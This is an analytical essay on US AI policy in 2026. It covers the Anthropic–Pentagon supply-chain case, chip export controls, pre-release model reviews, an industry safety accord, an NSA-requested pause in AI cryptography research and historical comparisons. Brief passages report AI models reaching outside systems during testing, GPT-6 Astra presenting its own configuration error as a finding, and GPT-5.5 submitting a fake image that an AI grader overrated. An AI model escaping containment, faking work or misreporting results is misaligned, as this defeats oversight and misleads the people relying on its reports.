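On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a separate designation under a 2018 law while it reviewed the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

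On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that the person's motives do not matter. Anthropic had argued that it had no way to shut Claude down. Katsas answered that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, whose behavior Anthropic would shape, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

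Judge Karen Henderson dissented, pointing out that the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious changes. This suggests that Congress meant deceptive acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Her reading seems more sensible. Nearly all software companies ship updates and set terms of use, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any of them as a security risk for refusing a new demand.

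Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

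Little of the Pentagon's power over Anthropic came from the money it paid. The prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 alone if agencies and defense contractors had to drop it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain the business, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### The June memorandum and a short-staffed office

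In June 2026, a few days after an executive order on testing frontier models before release, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Klare sees this as a way to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. Ending a contract is milder than a blacklist because it doesn't affect the supplier's other customers, but the vague wording makes it hard for companies to tell which restrictions would count against them.

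Trump also told agencies to bring in models from several vendors and to make sure that no AI system the military depends on can be disabled, degraded or modified without prior approval. These rules deal with the dangers Michael had described, and would have done so in March without any claim of sabotage. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but this does not meet Anthropic's objection to surveillance that the law allows.

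If suppliers cannot limit how the military uses AI, the limits have to come from the government. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In that same February, Hegseth told Anthropic to leave decisions about such limits to the Pentagon. The vacancies make it harder to accept that the Pentagon's own rules were enough protection, although the armed services have their own lawyers and testers who could also check how AI was used.

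The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its drone programs. Officials want it to start operating by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The memorandum required Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the new command will need to know what the directive allows.

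### Government budgets and company spending

DARPA paid for most of the country's AI research in the 1980s, but the Pentagon is now a minor customer. It asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and other unmanned vehicles. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on data centers and other capital investments in 2025. The four prototype agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which Alphabet spends in a little over three days at that rate.

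The comparison is rough, because Alphabet's data centers also run its search engine and YouTube. The Cipher Brief says that the Pentagon's budget did not match the ambitions of Hegseth's strategy, though it gives no figures. Private investors now carry most of the financial risk of overestimating AI. DARPA bore the loss when the Lisp machines it had bought soon went out of date. If chatbots disappoint the Pentagon, it can let its agreements lapse, leaving the companies with the data centers. The government takes on more risk when it reorganizes its forces around AI or relies on AI in combat.

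| Purchase or plan | Present performance | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Years of use in the field; faster than analysts in 2024, but less accurate | Strikes on more targets without more mistakes |
| Prototype agreements, 2025 | Text and code for civilian customers | Most of the intended military uses |
| GenAI.mil | Routine office work | Large savings of time across the department |
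| Classified-network agreements, 2026 | Some experience with Claude since 2024 | Better intelligence and decisions in war |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Drones that already work separately | Large forces of them acting together |

Some officers want the military to adopt AI much faster. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen urge the Army to be the first service to use AI "at scale, visibly," including in directing artillery and planning operations. They argue largely from expected gains, but they also want the Army to measure how much AI helps people with particular tasks, much as DARPA tested CALO. GenAI.mil would be an easy place to start, since its users do the same paperwork in thousands of offices.

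## Controls on chips, models and research findings, 2022–2026

While the Pentagon tried to get AI to its own forces, other American officials tried to keep it from China. They started with chips, then turned to AI models, and by late 2026 they were asking companies to stop some kinds of mathematical research.

### The October 2022 chip rules

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and needed "as large of a lead as possible." On October 7, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and said it would normally deny them. The department argued that China was using AI and supercomputers to modernize its military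 and monitor its citizens.

Officials believed that the best AI would need enormous computing power, that China could not soon make the chips itself, and that AI would matter a great deal in war. They had good evidence for the first two beliefs, but the third was mostly a forecast. Researchers had measured how models improve with more computing. Nvidia designed most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan made them, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

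The department scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. A year later the department closed this gap, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is answering questions.

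| Nvidia chip | Score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Near-ban from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025; sales allowed again from that July |
| H200 | 15,832 | Near-ban until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limit |

### The diffusion rule and the return of sales

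In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" let 18 close allies buy AI chips almost freely, kept the ban on China and other adversaries, and capped sales to everyone else. Officials feared that China would smuggle chips through third countries or rent time on computers there. The rule also required a license to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

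The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened them with paperwork and offended dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. The limit on models would probably also have become less useful over time. DeepSeek's V3, which impressed American researchers in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). At about six operations per active parameter for each token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the limit.

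Trump first tightened the chip rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Sales resumed that summer. In December he agreed to let China buy the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 on total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case approval of chips that score below 21,000 on that measure. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States and may ship China no more than half the computing power they sell to American customers.

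In the 1990s officials kept raising the limit on supercomputer exports because ordinary computers had passed it. That reason doesn't apply to the H200 decision, because China had no easy substitute for the chip. Trump's adviser David Sacks and Nvidia argued that Chinese companies that rely on American chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. That may be true of those companies, but the Chinese government had already shown that it wanted independence in August 2025, when its regulators discouraged companies from buying even the H20.

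### What the chip controls achieved

The controls made chips scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Smuggling made up part of the shortfall. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000.

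The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, while the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. The gap between downloadable and closed models was wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

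A country's AI companies can have far fewer chips than their rivals and still trail by only a few months. Epoch AI estimated that through 2024 the largest training runs used four to five times more computing each year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these trends multiplied the best models' effective computing power by 12 to 15 each year. At that pace, a company with one-tenth of its rival's computing would be 10 or 11 months behind, and one with half would be about 3 months behind. Chinese companies can also shorten the gap by training on the answers of American models, as American companies accuse them of doing.

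These figures cannot show how far behind China would be without the controls. They also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Still, Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and a lead of three to seven months matters only if AI keeps changing very fast.

If officials overestimated AI's military value, the chip rules mainly cost American companies sales and gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. If they underestimated AI, they were right to start early, but limiting chips does little to prevent dangerous abilities that need few chips. The controls work best if powerful AI keeps requiring huge numbers of chips, and they gain less time if AI methods improve quickly.

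### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them without human help. The company gave it only to a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

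Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as powerful, but officials soon had evidence from other sources. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had similar skills and added to the worry in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In June, a body of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-driven attacks on advanced systems: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

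Unlike most beliefs behind earlier controls, this one concerned what machines could already do. An engineer can also verify a security flaw easily by running the attack.

The White House had spent a year removing rules on AI, so it moved awkwardly toward asking companies for early access to their models. Trump was to sign an order on May 21 with technology executives present, but he canceled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that. Twelve days later he signed a lighter version without a ceremony. It asked companies for up to 30 days of access to new models before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed to make the order voluntary, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

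### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's central term is "covered frontier model," but the White House did not say in it which models qualify. Instead it set up a procedure:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. They set a threshold on those tests.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models cross it.
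4. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and similar systems can fix their software early.

The government may get more than the month of access before public release that news reports described, because the 30 days come before the partners' own testing. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share newly found flaws and decide which to fix first. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them.

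A threshold based on tests is better targeted than the diffusion rule's limit on training operations because it measures the ability that worries officials. But tests can miss abilities, and companies cannot easily dispute a classified test. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead warns that major developers might decline to take part or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

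In practice, developers have had less choice than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials treat companies alike.

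The review delays a company that agrees to it by at most a month, so it does little harm if officials have overestimated these models. If they have underestimated them, the review's value depends on how quickly people can repair software. Epoch AI estimated in October that anyone will be able to download a model with today's best cyber skills in six or seven months. The former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, whom Klare quotes, thinks China may be closer to its own Mythos than many in Washington hope. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment gains little from an extra month or half a year. The clearinghouse may therefore matter more than the review, but the order gave it no new money.

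### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. The incidents were further evidence that the models could break into real computers, and they raised a separate worry that companies might not control their own systems.

On September 29, the day he renamed AI "Super Intelligence," Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

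- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. No government agency checks whether they keep their promises, and the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility."

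An outside auditor and an independent board committee could be improvements, because staff who find a problem often cannot make their managers act. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. But under the accord, a company that ignores its auditor faces only embarrassment. Competition also gives each company a reason to check less than it would like, and the accord has no penalties to offset that pressure.

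A few days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to put the accord into practice. Its head, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force will also consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure. VandeHei thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton partly because he oversees the NSA, which has the staff to test the most capable models.

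Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body of this kind for American stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business. A similar body for AI would need comparable powers, which would probably take an act of Congress. Without them, the accord works well enough if frontier models turn out to be only moderately dangerous, since companies usually want to avoid scandals. If the models are much more dangerous, the accord relies most on voluntary restraint when companies have the most to lose by holding back.

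### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to install restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

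The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most Chinese AI would remain freely exportable. The draft also implies that China has AI worth protecting, and the success of its downloadable models supports this. China may also want controls as a bargaining tool, since it could offer to relax them in return for American chips.

Foreign customers will buy from someone else if Chinese officials overrate their technology. Simpler licensing for open-source models could be a serious gap if officials underrate the technology, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. Biden's diffusion rule had the same weakness because it did not cover published models. Both governments have treated open models mainly as a way to win users, which makes sense as long as the models are not very dangerous.

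### The pause in cryptography research

By the summer of 2026, AI models could also attack the mathematics that protects data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two results from Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use.

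The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why some such results are easier to trust than others. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see it recover secret keys. Nobody can check the AES attack that way because it is still far too slow to run, though it is faster than earlier ones. A computer can verify a formal proof of the result, but human experts still have to check that the proof establishes the right claim.

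That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption, VandeHei reports. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to stop. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Anthropic had held back since October, one of them said, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

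On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). But the NSA called the combined danger from AI and quantum computers "a significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to new encryption (text in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two statements are consistent because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once someone finds a practical attack.

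The new methods are called post-quantum cryptography because they are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind most of today's public-key encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the newly found weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. Researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

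Outsiders cannot check the findings, but there is good evidence that both companies take them seriously. They are moving up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, even though this is expensive and wins them no customers. British officials have also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

### Whether slowing research helps

According to Reuters, the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do, and demanding to see any important finding first. In the early 1980s, the agency had reviewed papers that a few dozen cryptographers submitted voluntarily. Reuters could not establish whether the new proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what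 when."

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the search for weaknesses in encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully, because others need time to fix them. But people trust an encryption method because experts have attacked it for decades and failed, so less testing would give them less reason to trust it. Also, no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers held this view long before AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement.

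Green argued in July that this is the best possible time for a new way of testing encryption, because the world is in the middle of replacing the encryption it uses (quoted in Willison, 2026). A flaw that AI finds in the replacements now may create some work for a committee, while the same flaw found in 2035 could mean replacing equipment everywhere a second time.

The NSA's reasonable answer is that a government can fix only the flaws it has time to fix, and that a spy can steal a working attack from a company's files much faster than a rival could discover it. This supports tight security and secrecy for particular findings. It is a weaker argument for stopping the research, which may reveal flaws that a rival will find anyway.

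The timing makes a long pause hard to justify. Trump's June 2026 encryption order gives agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption. A pause that covered the whole replacement would have to last for years. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

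The pause helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the attacks are real but so difficult that only the leading American companies can find them for several years. If AI is worse at breaking codes than the NSA fears, the pause mostly delays useful testing. If AI is better than the agency fears, foreign laboratories will probably find the same weaknesses, and American experts will know less about them. Requiring security clearances would make it even harder for the pause to help, because American AI companies employ many foreign cryptographers, and some could lose access to their own work.

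## What the earlier programs predict for frontier AI

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the NSA was right to ask for a pause in cryptography research. But governments have acted on beliefs about new technology many times since the 1940s, and most of those cases have known outcomes. The table compares thirteen cases from AI and computing with four from outside the field. The last column shows how long officials took to change course.

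| Belief | Evidence at the time | Rival invoked | Action | Result | Delay before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954: machines may translate Russian within five years | A demonstration with 250 dictionary entries | Soviet Union | About $20 million of research | Translations that people had to correct | 12 years |
| 1962: Soviet computers may run whole industries by 1970 | Soviet publications and plans | Soviet Union | A CIA branch and a White House panel | No national network | About a year at the White House, longer at the CIA |
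| 1976: practical speech recognition is too far off to fund | A disputed test | None | DARPA ended its program | Statistical methods later worked | 8 years |
| 1981: computers can translate and reason by about 1990 | Small logic programs | More advanced countries | $417 million from Japan | Fast machines that nobody bought | 11 years |
| 1981–83: Japan may dominate reasoning machines | Japan's plan and its success in memory chips | Japan | British, European and American programs | Japan captured no such market | About 10 years |
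| 1983: machines will see, speak and reason within ten years | Small expert systems and researchers' forecasts | Japan, then the Soviet Union | $1 billion from DARPA | Success in speech and parallel computing, failure in vision and expert systems | 4 to 6 years |
| 1983: computers can direct a defense against thousands of missiles | Expert panels' estimates | Soviet Union | SDI research | Never built | About 4 years |
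| 1984: speed limits can keep powerful computers from rivals | Few companies made them | Soviet Union, later Russia and China | Export licenses | Worked until cheap computers caught up | 1 to 3 years for each limit in the 1990s |
| 1990s: neural networks do not merit large-scale funding | Simpler methods often scored better | None | Small, scattered grants | Companies led deep learning after 2012 | Up to 16 years |
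| 2016: general AI is decades away | Industry experts' opinions | None | No plan for AGI | Undecided | 9 years until Congress ordered a plan |
| 2022: a lead in chips will bring a lead in military AI | Measured gains from more computing | China | Near-ban on the best chips, later loosened | China's best downloadable model about 3 months behind | Open |
| 2025–26: commercial models will make forces much more effective | Models that write text and code | China | Contracts and a department-wide portal | Wide access, unmeasured benefit | Open |
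| 2026: AI may soon break encryption | Weaknesses that AI companies found | China | A pause in some research | Secret | Open |
| *Outside AI* | | | | | |
| 1941: a uranium bomb is possible | Experiments and calculations | Germany | $2 billion | Working bombs in 1945 | None needed for the physics; about 3 years for the fear of Germany |
| 1949: the Soviet Union will probably lack a bomb until 1953 | Guesses about Soviet industry | Soviet Union | No rush to build a hydrogen bomb | A Soviet test that August | Weeks |
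| 1955: the Soviet Union will soon have more long-range bombers | An air show and guesses about factories | Soviet Union | About $900 million extra for the Air Force | Far fewer bombers than forecast | About 2 years |
| 1957: the Soviet Union will soon have hundreds of long-range missiles | Sputnik and guesses about factories | Soviet Union | More American missiles, sooner | A handful of Soviet missiles in 1961 | 4 years |

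Officials tended to take longer to correct underestimates of AI than overestimates, although the overestimates of machine translation and Japan's project each took more than ten years to correct. A machine's failure eventually exposes an overestimate. Underestimating AI produces no such test, so officials usually learn of the mistake when somebody else succeeds.

### The bomber gap, the missile gap and the atomic bomb

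In July 1955 American observers at a Moscow air show counted 28 of a new long-range bomber, the Bison. They probably counted some planes twice, because the pilots circled back out of sight. American analysts forecast hundreds of Bisons within a few years, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested. That summer U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and found few Bisons. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 in all.

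Belief in the missile gap lasted longer. In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, analysts used pictures from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The correction did not reverse the American buildup, which went on to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

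Photographs settled both questions because bombers and launchers are large enough for analysts to count. AI is easier to check in one respect, since Americans can download some Chinese models and test them. They cannot test a model that a Chinese laboratory keeps secret, and a satellite photograph of the laboratory's data center will not show how good the model is.

The decision to build the atomic bomb rested on much better evidence. In July 1941 a British committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, took the findings to President Roosevelt that October. The uranium bomb of August 1945 arrived about a year and a half later than the British had forecast, used more than five times as much uranium and was about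 eight times as powerful. Despite these errors, the physicists were right about how the bomb would work. The American program also funded several methods of making the explosive in parallel, because nobody knew which would work.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains that money could help the atomic bomb project so much in 1942 because the problem had a large "surface area". Researchers could divide it into parts that many people could work on at the same time, such as separating uranium and shaping the explosives around the core. Ten years earlier, even a hundred times the budget would probably not have produced a bomb, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed in 1983 that AI had reached this stage.

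DARPA also spent far less on Strategic Computing than the government spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program, each of which took about 0.4 percent of the country's economic output at its peak. Strategic Computing's $100 million a year was about 0.002 percent. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger program would achieve if the science were ready.

American analysts also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets exploded one that August.

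### How much so few cases can prove

In five of the cases, officials feared a rival's progress in a technology and the rival turned out to be well behind: German physics, Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles, Soviet cybernetics and Japanese reasoning machines. These cases are only weak evidence that officials always exaggerate such threats. If officials exaggerated just 55 percent of the time, they would still do so five times in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The Soviet atomic bomb is a counterexample, and including it makes the record five out of six.

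The cases are not independent, either. Three of the five alarms were about the Soviet Union and came within a span of about seven years, and some of the same agencies raised them. The cases are also famous because something went wrong. Historians have less reason to write about an office that correctly forecast a useful machine and bought it.

The records are also hard to trust. Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff to name a Strategic Computing document they could take at face value, and *ARPA and SCI* reports that the staff could not think of one. These cases can suggest what to watch for in 2026, but they don't provide a reliable failure rate.

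### Where the comparison holds

Officials still use rivals to sell programs. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, reports that President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." One can test such a claim by asking what would change without the rival. Kahn kept the same research when he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union in his plan. American companies would probably also keep building AI if China stopped competing, because they have customers. The chip controls would lose most of their purpose, so fear of China probably affects what the United States restricts more than how much AI it builds.

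The gap between demonstrations and daily use also persists. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65 percent of the standards for a human employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low. As a result, 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and Astra reported this as an important finding about the models.

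Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. DARPA's scout vehicle, by contrast, rarely became reliable enough at anything for its engineers to stop checking it.

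Armed forces add their own delays. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted for OpenAI with senior security officials, many of whom considered adoption the decisive problem. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the military to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in blaming slow customers rather than an unfinished product. But the services often declined to take over DARPA's prototypes, which is consistent with Danzig's complaint.

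Oversight is also late again. Strategic Computing's skeptical reviewers published their doubts a year after Congress had approved the money. In February 2026, most posts in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI were empty. Better AI will not easily replace the missing staff. An AI grader tried on one test of AI agents overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model.

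Controls also still have trouble keeping up with technology as it spreads. Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that trying to restrict knowledge of AGI would probably fail and would slow American progress (Chessen and Martell 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*). They point out that China can make up for scarce chips with older ones, more efficient methods and more electricity. Controls on models have also been unsteady. Gangwar notes that government directives had forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models (Gangwar 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). By November, a better Fable with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology was publicly available.

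### Where it breaks down

In 1983 DARPA funded machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas companies now fund machines that already work and can sell the results before the next model is finished. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean et al., 2024) puts the Manhattan Project at $27 billion and Apollo at $318 billion in today's money, and says private industry is now investing a roughly comparable amount.

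In 2020 Levin and Maas suggested watching investors for a sign that AGI was within reach. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, and they took this as evidence that informed people did not expect a large push to succeed. They estimated that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year. Alphabet alone invested more than that in 2025, though not all of it in AI. By this test, informed people now expect a large push to succeed, though investors can be wrong.

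The best evidence against the comparison is what the machines can do. The Remote Labor Index, the test that exposed the fake picture, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and clients paid an average of about $600. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

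| Date | Best score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | About 39 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | About 99 |

The first two scores come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the third from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the July gain came from a larger budget and a second AI agent that checked the first one's work. American export controls cut the July test short after 218 projects, so its score for all 240 is an estimate. If the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent, still almost six times the score of the previous October.

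AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs, and it passed (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026).

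In 1983, officials had to take researchers' word for what machines would do in 1990, but in 2026 they can give a model a task and see the result right away. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that leaders have a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, meaning that reading about AI has not convinced them the way using it might.

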